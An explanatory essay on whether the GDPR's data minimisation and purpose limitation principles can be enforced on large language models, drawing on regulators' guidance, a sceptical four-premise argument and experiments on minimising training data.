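# Can data minimisation be enforced on AI systems whose outputs are unpredictable?

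## The rule, the systems and the argument that they cannot be reconciled

Data minimisation is the rule in data protection law that an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a purpose it has specified. The best-known version is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was adopted in 2016 and has applied since 25 May 2018.

The rule works well for a payroll database because the employer knows why it holds the records, can read every field, and can delete any it doesn't need. The rule is harder to apply to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The developer trains the model on much of the public web, users give it tasks the developer never considered, and its answers can contain statements about real people that nobody asked for. People disagree about whether the rule can govern such a system at all.

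### What the law requires

Personal data is any information about a person who can be identified, either directly from a name or photograph or indirectly by combining details. Processing is almost anything an organisation does with that data, from collecting it to deleting it. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how the data is processed, and it has most of the duties under the law.

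Article 5 of the European Union's GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets out the principles for processing personal data. Article 5(1)(b), the purpose limitation principle, requires a controller to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in a way incompatible with them. The full clause, reprinted in Better Regulation's *Article 5 Principles relating to processing of personal data*, treats further processing for public-interest archiving, research and statistics as compatible if the controller respects certain safeguards. Article 5(1)(c), the data minimisation principle, requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes" of the processing.

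The rule requires data to be "adequate", so a lender that judges an applicant on half a credit record breaks it by holding too little. Most disputes are about whether data is "necessary", meaning that the controller could not reasonably achieve its purpose with less personal data or in a less intrusive way. A date of birth is necessary for calculating a pension but not for sending a newsletter. Minimisation therefore depends on purpose limitation, because a controller's data can be judged only against a purpose it has specified.

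The requirement for a specified purpose also appears in law that ranks above the GDPR. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) quotes Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, under which organisations must process personal data "for specified purposes". The paper adds that the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR still apply after a person has consented, so consent does not release a controller from minimisation.

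Article 5(2) adds accountability, which requires the controller to "be able to demonstrate compliance" with the principles (quoted in Eduverse's *Principles relating to processing of personal data*). When an authority inspects the payroll database, the employer has to show why it needs a field, so the authority does not have to prove that the field is superfluous.

Article 25 turns the principles into an engineering duty. Its first paragraph, known as data protection by design, requires controllers to build in suitable measures to put the principles, including data minimisation, into effect, both when they choose the means of processing and during the processing itself. Controllers may take account of "the state of the art, the cost of implementation" and the risks to people. The second paragraph, data protection by default, is stricter in tone. As reproduced on the website of DATUREX, a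 data protection firm in Dresden, it requires default settings that confine processing to the data each specific purpose needs. This applies to how much data the controller collects, how far it processes the data, how long it stores them and who can access them. By default, the controller must not make a person's data accessible to an indefinite number of others unless that person acts to allow it. A public chatbot that will recite a private individual's home address to anyone who asks is uncomfortably close to what this paragraph forbids.

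Hoofnagle and his co-authors describe parts of the GDPR as principles-based regulation, which is vague in places, phrased as aspiration, and tries to settle questions about data before they arise. They also observe that European regulators rarely expect perfect compliance. They were writing about companies in general, well before chatbots became a regulatory problem, but the observation bears on how much an authority would ask of an AI developer.

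The GDPR's text may change, because on 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) shows the proposed changes line by line. Pliauškaitė reported in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* on 3 December 2026 that legislators were still working on the package, so the adopted wording still applies.

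Guidance on what the wording means for AI comes largely from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national data protection authorities agree on common interpretations of the law. Its Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024, explains how the GDPR applies to developing and using AI models. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted on 7 July 2026, cover private organisations that copy web pages in bulk to train generative models.

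The Board has not yet finalised that draft. Consultation ran from 8 July to 30 October 2026, and in mid-November the EDPB's consultation page still offered only the first version. The next plenary is scheduled for 15 and 16 December, but a final text could easily take longer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which concern the EU's law on online platforms, took from 11 September 2025 to 17 September 2026 to go from consultation draft to final version. The web scraping draft is good evidence of how the authorities think, but any part of it may still change.

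### How a language model works, and where the personal data sits

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To build one, developers first gather text, much of it from the web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the model receives a passage and gives each possible next token a probability. The training software measures the error as −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is about 0.1 if p is 0.9 and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. The software then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error, and moves on to the next passage. This procedure does not distinguish a rule of grammar from a telephone number. When a passage contains a telephone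 number, reducing the error means raising the probability of those digits. If the passage appears often enough in the data, the finished model may reproduce the number in full, which engineers call memorisation.

Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, or to fit a model to a particular trade. The smaller set can be more personal than the web at large. In one worked example in the EDPB's draft, a provider fine-tunes a model on two years of discussion inside a closed group of 5,000 people, including full names and email addresses.

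After training the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. A user types a prompt. The company that runs the service usually adds instructions of its own, and often adds documents too, which its software has fetched from a web search or from the customer's files because they look relevant. The model gives every candidate for the next token a score, z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

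p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The operator chooses the temperature, T. Suppose three candidate tokens score 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent; at T = 0.5 the top scorer's probability rises to about 87 per cent. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

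Personal data can sit in five places along this route:

- The training data, which is a stored collection of files. Somebody can search it, at least in principle.
- The model's weights, which have no row or field for any person but from which the model may reproduce memorised passages.
- Prompts and retrieved documents. A user may paste in a colleague's sick note, or the software may fetch a folder of job applications.
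- Outputs, meaning the text that the model generates.
- Stored logs, the copies of prompts, documents and outputs that operators keep to find faults, detect abuse or train later models.

The same fact can end up in the training data, the weights, the outputs and the logs. Suppose a village newsletter printed a woman's home address in 2014. A scraper copies the page into a training set, the address leaves a trace in the weights, the model outputs it in answer to a stranger's question, and the operator logs the exchange and later uses the log for training. If the operator then deletes the newsletter page from the training set, the other copies remain. The company that trains a model is often not the one that runs it for customers, so different organisations may control the data at different stages, and each must justify the data it handles by its own purpose.

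Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra make a related point in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). They write that data governance developed around a record with an owner, a location and a lifecycle. They distinguish seven states that information passes through in newer systems (collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon) and argue that questions of origin, accuracy, legal basis and retention change with each state. A payroll record mostly stays in the collected state, while the woman's address has passed through several states before anyone complains.

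### Four things that "unpredictable" can mean

People call the output of these systems unpredictable for at least four reasons, some of which matter much more for minimisation than others.

Random sampling is the most familiar source of unpredictability and matters least. A chatbot asked the same question twice will word its answers differently because the software draws tokens at random. But a random process can still have a known set of results, as a die does. An operator who sets the temperature close to zero will get nearly the same answer to a question every time and still be unable to state what the answers to a million unseen prompts will contain. Randomness does cause trouble in testing. If a prompt draws out somebody's address once in a thousand attempts, a tester who tries it a hundred times has about a 90 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 100) of never seeing the address,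 but if a million users each sent that prompt once, about a thousand would see it.

Open-ended use is a more serious problem, because whether data is necessary depends on the purpose it is used for. The same model may draft a tenancy agreement and summarise a family quarrel, though the developer listed neither use. When a use is unlisted, nobody has worked out what data is necessary for it.

Outputs can also contain personal information that was not in any document. Some of it is inferred. From a few years of somebody's forum posts, a model may correctly infer the town where the writer lives, although no post names it. The EDPB warns in its draft that models could infer additional information about individuals from data about them and other people. Other information is fabricated, as when an answer attributes a criminal conviction to a real person who has none. Both weaken any plan to solve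 the problem by cleaning the training data, because even thorough cleaning cannot remove information that was never there.

The last meaning concerns the weights, in which nobody can look a person up. Engineers can prompt a model and examine its outputs, which can prove that it contains a particular fact but can hardly prove that it doesn't. This matters because Article 5(2) requires the controller to demonstrate compliance. The difficulty begins before the weights exist, because an organisation may struggle to determine exactly whose personal data a scraped collection contains, as the EDPB concedes.

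For data protection, it is useful to define "unpredictable" more narrowly than in everyday speech. An output is unpredictable if nobody can list in advance the personal data it will contain.

### Controls before and after the output

A controller faced with such outputs can act before or after the system delivers them. Ex ante controls take effect before personal data reaches a user or anyone else outside, and include limits on what users may ask and which files the software may fetch. Ex post controls take effect once the system has delivered the text, and include monitoring, deletion, blocking at a person's request and fines.

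An output filter is software that checks generated text and blocks or edits it before delivery. It counts as a control before the output, even though it runs after the model has generated the text, because the dividing line is delivery, and no outsider has seen the text when the filter acts. This line makes sense under Article 25(2), which covers the accessibility of data as well as its amount, since a working filter keeps the data from becoming accessible. The filter does not undo the processing already done on the provider's machines, and a copy of the blocked text may well remain in the logs.

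In practice, controls that act before an output is delivered are not always distinct from those that act afterwards. Many chatbots display text as the model generates it, so a filter that needs a whole sentence must either delay the display or act after part of the sentence is on the screen. A blocklist, a list of names or facts that a system may not output, usually starts with a complaint about something already delivered, but then acts before every new answer. The EDPB's draft also combines the two approaches. For data that the GDPR protects more strictly, such as data on health, religion and sexual orientation, the Board expects developers to apply output filters while building a system, then to monitor its output constantly and strengthen the filters when they miss something.

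### The sceptical argument

The law asks controllers to think ahead, and these systems make thinking ahead difficult. Some of the material for a sceptical case comes from the authorities. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary on the web scraping draft, calls the Board unusually candid: it admits that controllers may not know what they have collected, that nobody can easily make a trained model unlearn, and that some of the legal assessments belong partly to other authorities and courts. The commentary welcomes the admissions. A sceptic would go further and argue like this:

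1. Controllers must judge necessity against a specified purpose, and a general-purpose model has none.
2. The duty to minimise covers outputs.
3. Nobody can list in advance the personal data that an open-ended generator will produce.
4. No available control keeps that data within the limits of what is necessary.

So nobody can enforce data minimisation on such a system.

Of the four premises, Premise 1 does the most to undermine the rule on its own. A developer that must name a purpose seems to have two choices. It can name a broad one, such as building a capable general model, but then almost any text on the web looks useful and the rule excludes nothing. Or it can name a narrow one, such as answering customers' questions about software, but that description is false from the day the model goes on sale. If neither will do, the rule fails at the training stage, before the model has produced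 any output, and the argument doesn't need the other three premises. The developer's best reply is that a broad purpose can still be specific enough to exclude some data. Whether that is true depends on how much detail the law requires.

The remaining premises together form a separate argument for the same conclusion, and that argument needs all of them. If premise 2 were false, a developer that selected its training data properly would have met its duty, whatever the model later generated. Article 5(1)(c) applies to personal data in general and has no exception for machine-generated text. It is less clear that an invented sentence about a real person counts as personal data, or that the law expects a controller to prevent every such sentence, since Article 25 refers to cost and the state of the art.

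Almost everyone would accept premise 3, but it may not be enough to support the sceptic's conclusion. A pharmacy cannot list next year's customers either, but it complies by deciding in advance which details to record about each one. Being unable to list the data therefore does not always mean being unable to limit it. The sceptic replies that the pharmacy has a form with fields, while a text generator has no form and can produce any detail about anyone. It is unclear whether restricting a system's task, sources and permitted kinds of answer can limit the data as the form does.

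Premise 4 is a claim about engineering, and the only one of the four that a new technique could overturn. Whether it holds also depends on the standard that the law sets. A controller whose filter catches 95 of every 100 offending answers would breach a duty to prevent them all, but may meet a duty to take appropriate measures.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion depends on what "enforce" means. If it means guaranteeing that no unnecessary personal data ever appears, the sceptic has a strong case, but few laws could be enforced in that sense. Police enforce speed limits without making speeding impossible. If it means that an authority can find a breach, order changes and impose a fine, unpredictable outputs make enforcement harder but do not rule it out. The argument may also not help developers who find it attractive, because a rule that a system cannot satisfy still applies,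 and the natural legal inference is that the system is unlawful. The EDPB leans that way in its draft. It concedes that it is "not obvious" how a controller can meet the accountability principle with scraped data, then immediately insists that the controller must meet it.

What follows tests each of the four premises, beginning with purpose.

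## Whether a general-purpose model can have a specified purpose

The necessity test can be no more precise than the purpose the controller has specified. Under Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024), the processing must allow the controller to pursue its purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way of pursuing it. If the purpose is vague enough, the controller easily meets both conditions.

Suppose a software company wants to train its support chatbot on ten years of customer emails, which would raise the share of questions it answers correctly from 90 to 90.2 per cent. If the stated purpose is "to improve our services", the emails serve it because they make the chatbot more accurate, and a less intrusive method would not be enough because a smaller set might lose part of the gain. The same reasoning would justify using the next ten years of emails. If the purpose is instead to answer questions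 about the current version of the software, emails about discontinued products do not serve it. Customers' names and telephone numbers are unnecessary, because the model would learn just as much about the software from redacted emails.

The EDPB's wording has shifted slightly in a way that helps developers with vague purposes. Its 2026 web scraping draft asks whether there is an "equally effective and less intrusive" alternative. A developer whose purpose is to build the most capable model it can will reject any alternative that lowers performance by even a fraction of a percentage point. Recital 39 of the GDPR is stricter, since it allows processing only if the purpose "could not reasonably be fulfilled by other means".

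Regulators objected to vague purposes long before chatbots. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, considered "improving user experience" too general in most cases (Biega and Finck, 2021, *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*). In 2014 the Dutch authority ordered Google to stop relying on "the provision of the Google service" as a purpose. Canadian regulators found that building ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose, but that description alone is too vague to determine which data the builder needs.

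### What regulators ask developers to write down

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection in the United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In its February 2024 consultation paper, *Generative AI second call for evidence*, the ICO proposed three separate purposes: collecting scraped data, developing a model, and building an application on that model. A developer that documents a single purpose for all three cannot show which data each stage needs. The ICO wants each purpose to be clear to the developer, to the people in the training data, to the people whose data the finished system handles, and to the ICO itself. It objects to "developing a generative AI model" as a purpose because the developer will struggle to explain why it needs particular types of personal data.

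This division works well for applications. A firm that builds a tool to answer customer emails has an ordinary purpose that is about as easy to judge as payroll. The division helps much less at the training stage, because separating a vague purpose from two clearer ones does not make it clearer. The ICO concedes that purposes are harder to define at an early stage, and asks developers to consider the functions the model will have and the kinds of deployment that could follow.

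Developers and law firms told the ICO that open-ended uses made it hard to be explicit about purpose at the training stage. Some civil society groups argued that nobody could define a specific purpose at that point, which, if true, would make the training unlawful. Financial firms worried that purposes fixed during development would limit what they could later do with a model. Trade bodies objected that development and deployment run in cycles, for example when a model keeps learning from use.

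The ICO received 46 responses to its consultation and did not change its position. Its reply, *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle*, reports that 12 respondents, or 75 per cent, agreed with the ICO's analysis. That percentage must be of the 16 people who filled in the survey, leaving out the 30 who replied by email. Respondents on all sides asked for examples of a training purpose that would be specific enough, and the ICO promised only to consider the request for its next AI guidance.

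For a system with no settled use, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, requires the developer to name both the type of system and the functions it can reasonably foresee. It accepts "development of a large language model" if the developer adds a list of abilities, such as answering questions, drafting emails and reports, writing code, translating, summarising and classifying text. It rejects "development of a generative AI model" because that names no abilities. It also rejects a model "to identify a person's age" because that leaves out the type of system. The type affects which data is needed, since a system that guesses age from faces needs photographs and one that guesses it from voices needs recordings.

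The approved description of a language model is very wide and rules out hardly any documents. A medical forum shows a model how upset people write, which helps with sentiment analysis, and a village newsletter helps it write newsletters. The description does give some grounds for excluding details within documents, since nothing on the CNIL's list requires a villager's street address. The CNIL also recommends, as good practice, that developers state which functions they have excluded by design and which foreseeable abilities carry the most risk.

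The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions under a parallel regulation, takes a similar position. In *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), it asks for a purpose at every stage and gives the example of an institution that wants a translation system. The institution trains a language model on non-personal data, adapts it to EU terminology with publicly available personal data, and then runs it on whatever staff paste in. Writing down a purpose for each stage lets the institution see that the first needs no personal data. The example is easy, though, because the institution knew from the start that it wanted translations.

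Paragraph 64 of the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 is the closest thing to a common EU position for private developers. The EDPB accepts that a developer may not know how people will eventually use a model, but says authorities should expect "a certain degree of detail" about the context. That detail may include the type of model, its expected functions, whether the developer will sell or distribute it, and whether its use is mainly commercial or for research. The CNIL's formula is similar but makes the type and functions compulsory, whereas the EDPB offers them as examples.

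Paragraph 50 of the web scraping draft looks more lenient. When a general-purpose model's precise use is undecided, the EDPB recommends that the developer refer to the objective of development, in particular whether it is commercial, public or scientific and whether it is internal or external. But the paragraph concerns legitimate interests, the legal ground that allows necessary processing unless the affected people's interests outweigh it. The Board distinguishes an interest, meaning the wider benefit a company hopes for, from the purpose of the processing. On purpose limitation, the draft only refers back to the 2024 opinion. "Commercial and external" describes nearly every chatbot on sale, so it cannot be used to decide whether an email is necessary. A developer that follows paragraph 50 still needs a list of functions before anyone can apply the minimisation rule.

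### Whether the principle is out of date

Some writers would drop the requirement to specify a purpose. Biega and Finck quote Voss and Padova, who wrote in 2015 that innovation depends on "allowing data to be processed without a pre-determined purpose", and Moerel and Prins, who concluded in 2016 that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned". They were writing about big data, but the argument is stronger for general-purpose models, because much of their value comes from uses that people discover after training. A purpose fixed before collection would forbid those uses unless it were worded very broadly. On this view, it would be better to leave collection alone and police harmful uses. CIPL (2024), a policy think tank, takes a milder position and asks regulators to adapt their reading of the principles as technology changes.

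Biega and Finck answer partly with evidence that extra data often brings diminishing returns, including a 2008 study in which Krause and Horvitz found this for personalised search. This answer is limited because a company competing to build the best model may still want a small gain. A better reply is that policing use alone comes too late for some harms. Once a model has memorised an address, an authority would have to watch every user who might ask for it. A list of functions also does not forbid unforeseen uses. A model whose purpose includes summarising can summarise a kind of document that did not exist when the developer wrote the list.

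Biega and Finck themselves raise a more awkward objection, that purpose specification is largely "an exercise in skilled legal drafting". A video service that collects viewing histories for "improving user experience" fails the requirement, while one that collects the same histories to "provide personalized video recommendations" probably meets it. The drafting does have some effect, because the second service would find it hard to justify collecting its viewers' contact lists. But Biega and Finck point out that outsiders have virtually no way to check whether a company's privacy policy matches what it does.

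Biega and Finck find the rule against incompatible reuse more forceful. Under this rule, a shop that collects an address for billing cannot use the address to recommend products by location. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists what a controller must weigh: the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for people, and the safeguards. Biega and Finck also suggest a way to compute compatibility. If data that improves one measure of performance also improves another, the two purposes may be compatible, as when ratings of hiking gear help a shop to recommend hiking clothes. That test is far too permissive for language models, because text that improves a model at one task tends to improve it at many others. Compatibility for these models has to depend on what people could expect when they provided their data.

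### Attaching a purpose to the model

The rules discussed so far attach purposes to personal data. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024 preprint, published in a law journal in 2025), Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose attaching them to trained models as well. They imagine a hospital research group that trains a model on patients' voice recordings to predict depression and other psychiatric conditions. The patients volunteered their data to improve treatment. The group anonymises everything, and an insurance company then acquires the model and runs it on people who call its hotline.

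Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's argument depends on the GDPR covering only personal data. If the model's weights are truly anonymous, the GDPR does not limit the model to the purpose for which the patients' data was collected. The GDPR applies again when the insurer scores a caller, but a caller who refuses consent may not get a policy. The caller also never appeared in the training data and had no say in its purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would therefore let people train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone who wanted to train on a dataset would have to prove what those purposes were, even if the data were now anonymous. Developers of models open to high-risk reuse would have to register with a supervisory authority.

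The gap may be smaller for chatbots. The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about people in its training set is insignificant. A chatbot that recites people's addresses fails that test, so the GDPR still governs it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal would therefore matter most where engineers have succeeded in removing personal data. They could fairly reply that this is their point, since under present law good anonymisation also removes the limit on purpose. They answer the complaint that their rule would block useful research by arguing that patients will stop volunteering data if they cannot trust where it goes.

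A purpose is harder to specify for a general-purpose model because its training data may be scraped from millions of sources, whereas a hospital dataset has one. If the purpose that counts is the one each source had for publishing, such as a village's reason for putting out a newsletter, no developer could train a general model on the scrape. If the scraper's purpose counts, the developer can write "a general language model", and almost every later use complies. For these models, the proposal would probably have to become a list of forbidden reuses, such as insurance scoring, that is distributed with the weights.

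### Three cases

A developer that publishes a text model's weights for anyone to download and adapt will never learn most of its uses. The CNIL does not think this prevents the developer from specifying a purpose. In its example, an organisation releases an image classifier without any particular use in mind, and others use it to measure attendance on station platforms or to find defects in products. Each of these users must define its own purpose, and the developer should remind them of this and plan for the risks it can foresee. The text model's developer can accurately describe its own purpose as releasing a model with certain functions to the public.

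Ruschemeier, in *Generative AI and Data Protection*, considers it difficult, if not impossible, to keep a model's uses compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected once many third parties can reach the model through an interface. A developer that releases its model's weights cannot see those uses, and forbidding insurance scoring in the licence will not get a copy back from an insurer. The developer still controls the training data, but it cannot change what the model was trained on in copies already released. It should therefore have to justify using personal data more strictly than a company that keeps its model behind its own filters.

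An employer might ask a general assistant to rank job applicants' CVs. The EDPS uses almost the same example and distinguishes the original training on public sources, the fine-tuning on historical recruitment data, and the use by human resources staff. The general purpose of the original training does little harm here, because the employer has a narrow purpose of its own. The employer needs an applicant's qualifications, but not anything the assistant may have memorised about her from a forum.

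The employer runs into difficulty if it fine-tunes the assistant on old applications. Past candidates sent their CVs to get a job, and those it rejected would hardly expect their CVs to train software that judges later applicants. The employer would have to show that training is compatible with the original purpose, or establish it as a separate purpose with its own legal ground. The developer's statement of purpose gives applicants little protection, because the CNIL's approved wording includes classifying text, which covers sorting CVs. A developer that followed the CNIL's good practice would also name recruitment as a risk, because the EU's AI Act classes it as a high-risk use.

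A user pastes a colleague's sick note into a chatbot and asks for help with a sympathetic reply. The provider later wants to train its next model on the conversation. Under the factors in Article 6(4), this reuse looks incompatible with the original purpose, because the note contains health data, the user wanted only a reply, the colleague knows nothing about it, and the next model might reproduce details from the note. Reusing a question about spreadsheet formulas, with the account details removed, might well be compatible.

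A provider can try to avoid the compatibility test by announcing at the outset that it will train on conversations. Ruschemeier quotes an OpenAI privacy policy for EU users under which the company uses content to improve its services, for instance "to train the models that run our services". Regulators reject purposes as general as improving services. The training example is clearer about what will happen to users' words, but it doesn't limit which words the company may use. Ruschemeier argues that only consent can justify training on prompts, and that a user cannot consent for somebody else. The ICO is less strict, and suggests that compatibility may be easier to establish for an organisation that has a direct relationship with the people concerned. A chatbot provider has that relationship with the user but not with the colleague, so on either view the sick note should stay out of the training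 set.

Controllers get little help in judging whether a new use of data is compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. The EDPB left compatibility out of Opinion 28/2024, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier complain that controllers assess the criteria themselves. Compatibility has the least guidance of any part of purpose limitation, although Biega and Finck think it is the part that constrains controllers most.

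### How specific is specific enough

Necessity is meaningful only if someone other than the developer can read the purpose and identify data the developer does not need. "Developing AI" and "a commercial model for external customers" both fail this test. The CNIL's combination of type and functions passes because it makes a stranger's address irrelevant, but only narrowly, since nearly every web page remains relevant.

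The purpose would be much more useful if it also stated what the model is not for and set a standard of performance. If a developer writes that its model is not meant to supply information about private individuals, then people-search sites and leaked contact lists do not belong in the training data, even if they might improve the model's general ability. A standard of performance, such as translating as well as a named earlier system, is useful because a developer that only wants the best possible model can always claim to need more data. The CNIL recommends but does not require the first addition, and none of these regulators asks for the second. The legal minimum is therefore too low for the necessity test to work well.

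The sceptic's first premise is false as it stands, because a model can have many functions and still have a purpose that excludes some data. But minimisation cannot stop a developer from choosing a bad purpose. If a company states that its model exists to answer any question about any living person, home addresses become relevant to that purpose. An objector would then have to argue that the purpose is not legitimate, or that the interests of the people concerned outweigh the company's.

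## What personal data is necessary for training

Article 5(1)(c) allows a developer to train only on the personal data necessary for its specified purpose. A general language model needs an enormous amount of text, and much of what people write is about other people, but that doesn't mean the model needs everything the text reveals about them.

### Fewer records or less detail in each

A developer can reduce personal data in two ways. Horizontal minimisation means keeping fewer records, and vertical minimisation means keeping less detail in each one. If a village newsletter in the training data printed a woman's home address, the developer could minimise horizontally by removing the page, or vertically by keeping the page and blanking out the address.

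*SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, divides vertical minimisation further. A hospital can delete a patient's age, replace it with a range such as 40 to 49, or alter it slightly at random. The survey also describes transformative minimisation, in which the hospital converts each record into a list of numbers that people cannot read.

Horizontal minimisation fully protects the people whose records the developer drops, but nobody else. With language models it can make things worse for those who remain. Suppose a developer has enough compute to process 1,000 billion tokens and has collected 500 billion. The model trains on each passage twice. If the developer halves the collection and uses the same compute, the model trains on each remaining passage four times, and Staab and colleagues point out that repetition increases the risk of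 memorisation. They cite earlier work for this and did not measure it themselves, but it fits the way pre-training works, since every pass over a telephone number makes those digits a little more probable. A developer that cuts its data should therefore also consider training for less time.

Deduplication, or removing repeated copies, avoids the problem. If archive sites hold 40 copies of the newsletter, a model trained on all of them processes the woman's address 40 times in each pass. The fortieth copy adds almost nothing to what the model learned from the first, so it is hard to think of less necessary personal data. In its draft on web scraping, the EDPB mentions removing duplicates only as a way to improve data quality and leaves it out of its list of minimisation measures, where it belongs. However, software that looks for matching passages will miss the same address on a differently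 worded page.

### Necessity as a calculation

Machine-learning researchers have turned the necessity test into a calculation. Let D be the full dataset, D′ any part of it, and U a score for how well a model does its job after training on that data. The developer looks for the smallest D′ for which

U(D′) ≥ U(D) − e

The tolerance, e, is the loss of performance the developer must accept to use less data. Data in D but not in D′ is unnecessary.

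Suppose an energy supplier has 100,000 old customer emails and wants a chatbot to answer billing questions. It trains the chatbot on samples of these emails of different sizes and measures the share of test questions the chatbot answers correctly.

| Emails used for training | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90.2% |
| 50,000 | 90.0% |
| 20,000 | 89.4% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% |

If e is one percentage point, the chatbot must score at least 89.2 per cent. A sample of 20,000 emails is enough, so the other 80,000 are unnecessary. If e is half a point, the supplier needs 50,000 emails, and if e is a tenth of a point, it needs all 100,000. The supplier can apply the same test to the details in the emails. If it blanks out names and telephone numbers in the 20,000 emails and the chatbot still scores 89.3 per cent, those details are unnecessary too. If it blanks out the dates of meter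 readings and the score falls to 80 per cent, the dates are necessary.

The result depends heavily on the tolerance e, and the GDPR gives no figure for it. The EDPB's phrase "equally effective" amounts to setting e at zero, while the word "reasonably" in Recital 39 suggests a value above zero without specifying it.

Nobody can run the test exactly, because thirty emails have more than a billion possible subsets and each subset needs its own training run. Researchers instead use shortcuts that find a small sufficient dataset without proving it is the smallest. The test also counts every email equally, although one may describe a miscarriage to explain a missed payment and another may only say thank you.

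### What the experiments found

In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) tested data minimisation on systems that recommend films. They used data from about 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films, and gave the systems the complete ratings of 70 per cent of them. For each of the others, they gave the systems only a few ratings and measured how well they predicted the ratings held back for testing.

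When the researchers used only one rating per person, withholding 99 per cent of the ratings the system could have used, its predictions got only slightly worse. On a scale from half a star to five stars, the typical error of one common algorithm rose from 0.82 to 0.88 when they chose the rating at random. An older algorithm lost more accuracy, with its error rising from 0.92 to 1.06. These small losses are less impressive than they look, because 61 per cent of all ratings were 3, 3.5 or 4 stars, so even a crude guess is seldom far out. The system had also learned from the complete histories of the other 70 per cent of users. The experiment therefore shows that a new user needs to reveal little to a system that has already collected a lot of data from other people. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025), a later study of recommender systems, treats minimising the data used to serve people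 and the data used to train the system as separate problems.

Biega and colleagues also compared two ways of applying the tolerance. The first requires the average loss across all users to stay within e, and the second requires each user's own loss to stay within e. The average loss barely changed, but some users got much worse recommendations. The characteristics that the researchers measured, such as how many films a person had rated, mostly did little to explain which users these would be. A controller that wanted to maintain good recommendations for everyone would have to keep more data, and could not easily tell which users' data it needed.

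Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, went on to minimise the training data itself. They treat a dataset as a table with a row for each person and a column for each field, and use an algorithm to choose which cells to remove. It might keep one customer's age and another's account balance. It removes as many cells as it can while a model trained on the remaining data still performs within the tolerance on the complete data.

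One dataset, from a bank's telemarketing campaign, covered 11,162 customers, and about a quarter of their records were used for training. The best method kept 18.75 per cent of the cells in the training data with a 2 per cent drop in accuracy, and 6.25 per cent with a 5 per cent drop. By the necessity test, the bank had collected far more data than it needed.

Another result makes the test harder to use in law. The researchers ran the same method on the bank data five times, changing only its random starting conditions and keeping a quarter of the cells each time. Even the two most similar datasets overlapped by only 25.51 per cent. If that figure is the share of one run's cells that another run also kept, two quarters chosen at random would overlap by about as much. The bank can therefore show that it needs roughly a quarter of the data, but not that it needs any particular customer's balance,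 because another quarter without that balance would do as well. Nor can the customer show that the bank should have left her balance out.

The researchers also tested privacy on a set of 1,797 images of handwritten digits. They cut the data to about a fifth, but for most methods an attacker who held the original images could still match nearly all of them to their reduced versions. The methods had removed the cells that were least useful to the model and left the ones that made each image distinctive. When the researchers changed the method to also consider how distinctive each field was, they more than halved this risk for the same loss of accuracy. Which data a controller removes can matter more than how much. For example, a bank that deletes 80 per cent of its cells but keeps the telephone numbers has done little to protect its customers' privacy.

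These experiments used small classification models, and the rest of the field looks similar. Staab and colleagues reviewed 13 families of relevant techniques and found that studies explicitly about data minimisation use almost only tabular and recommendation data. Their inventory of datasets lists scraped web text only under data selection, a field that chooses training text for efficiency. They found no agreed way to measure usefulness or privacy. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, likewise observes that machine-learning systems usually have no direct, measurable way to verify that data is necessary.

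Some privacy techniques conflict with each other. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single example has much effect on the finished model, which limits memorisation. But a developer that uses it needs more training data to reach the same accuracy, so it has to choose between collecting less data and reducing the risk that the model reveals training data.

### Why the test falters for a general-purpose model

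The energy supplier could write down U because it knew what its chatbot was for. For a general-purpose model, U has to cover tasks that nobody has listed. The developer can measure performance only on the tests it has, so an experiment that removes data cannot show whether that data is needed for uses outside those tests.

Suppose a developer removes all posts from patient forums, retrains the model, and sees no change on any of its 50 tests. The developer can't tell whether the posts were unnecessary or taught the model something the tests don't cover, such as how people describe chest pain in everyday words.

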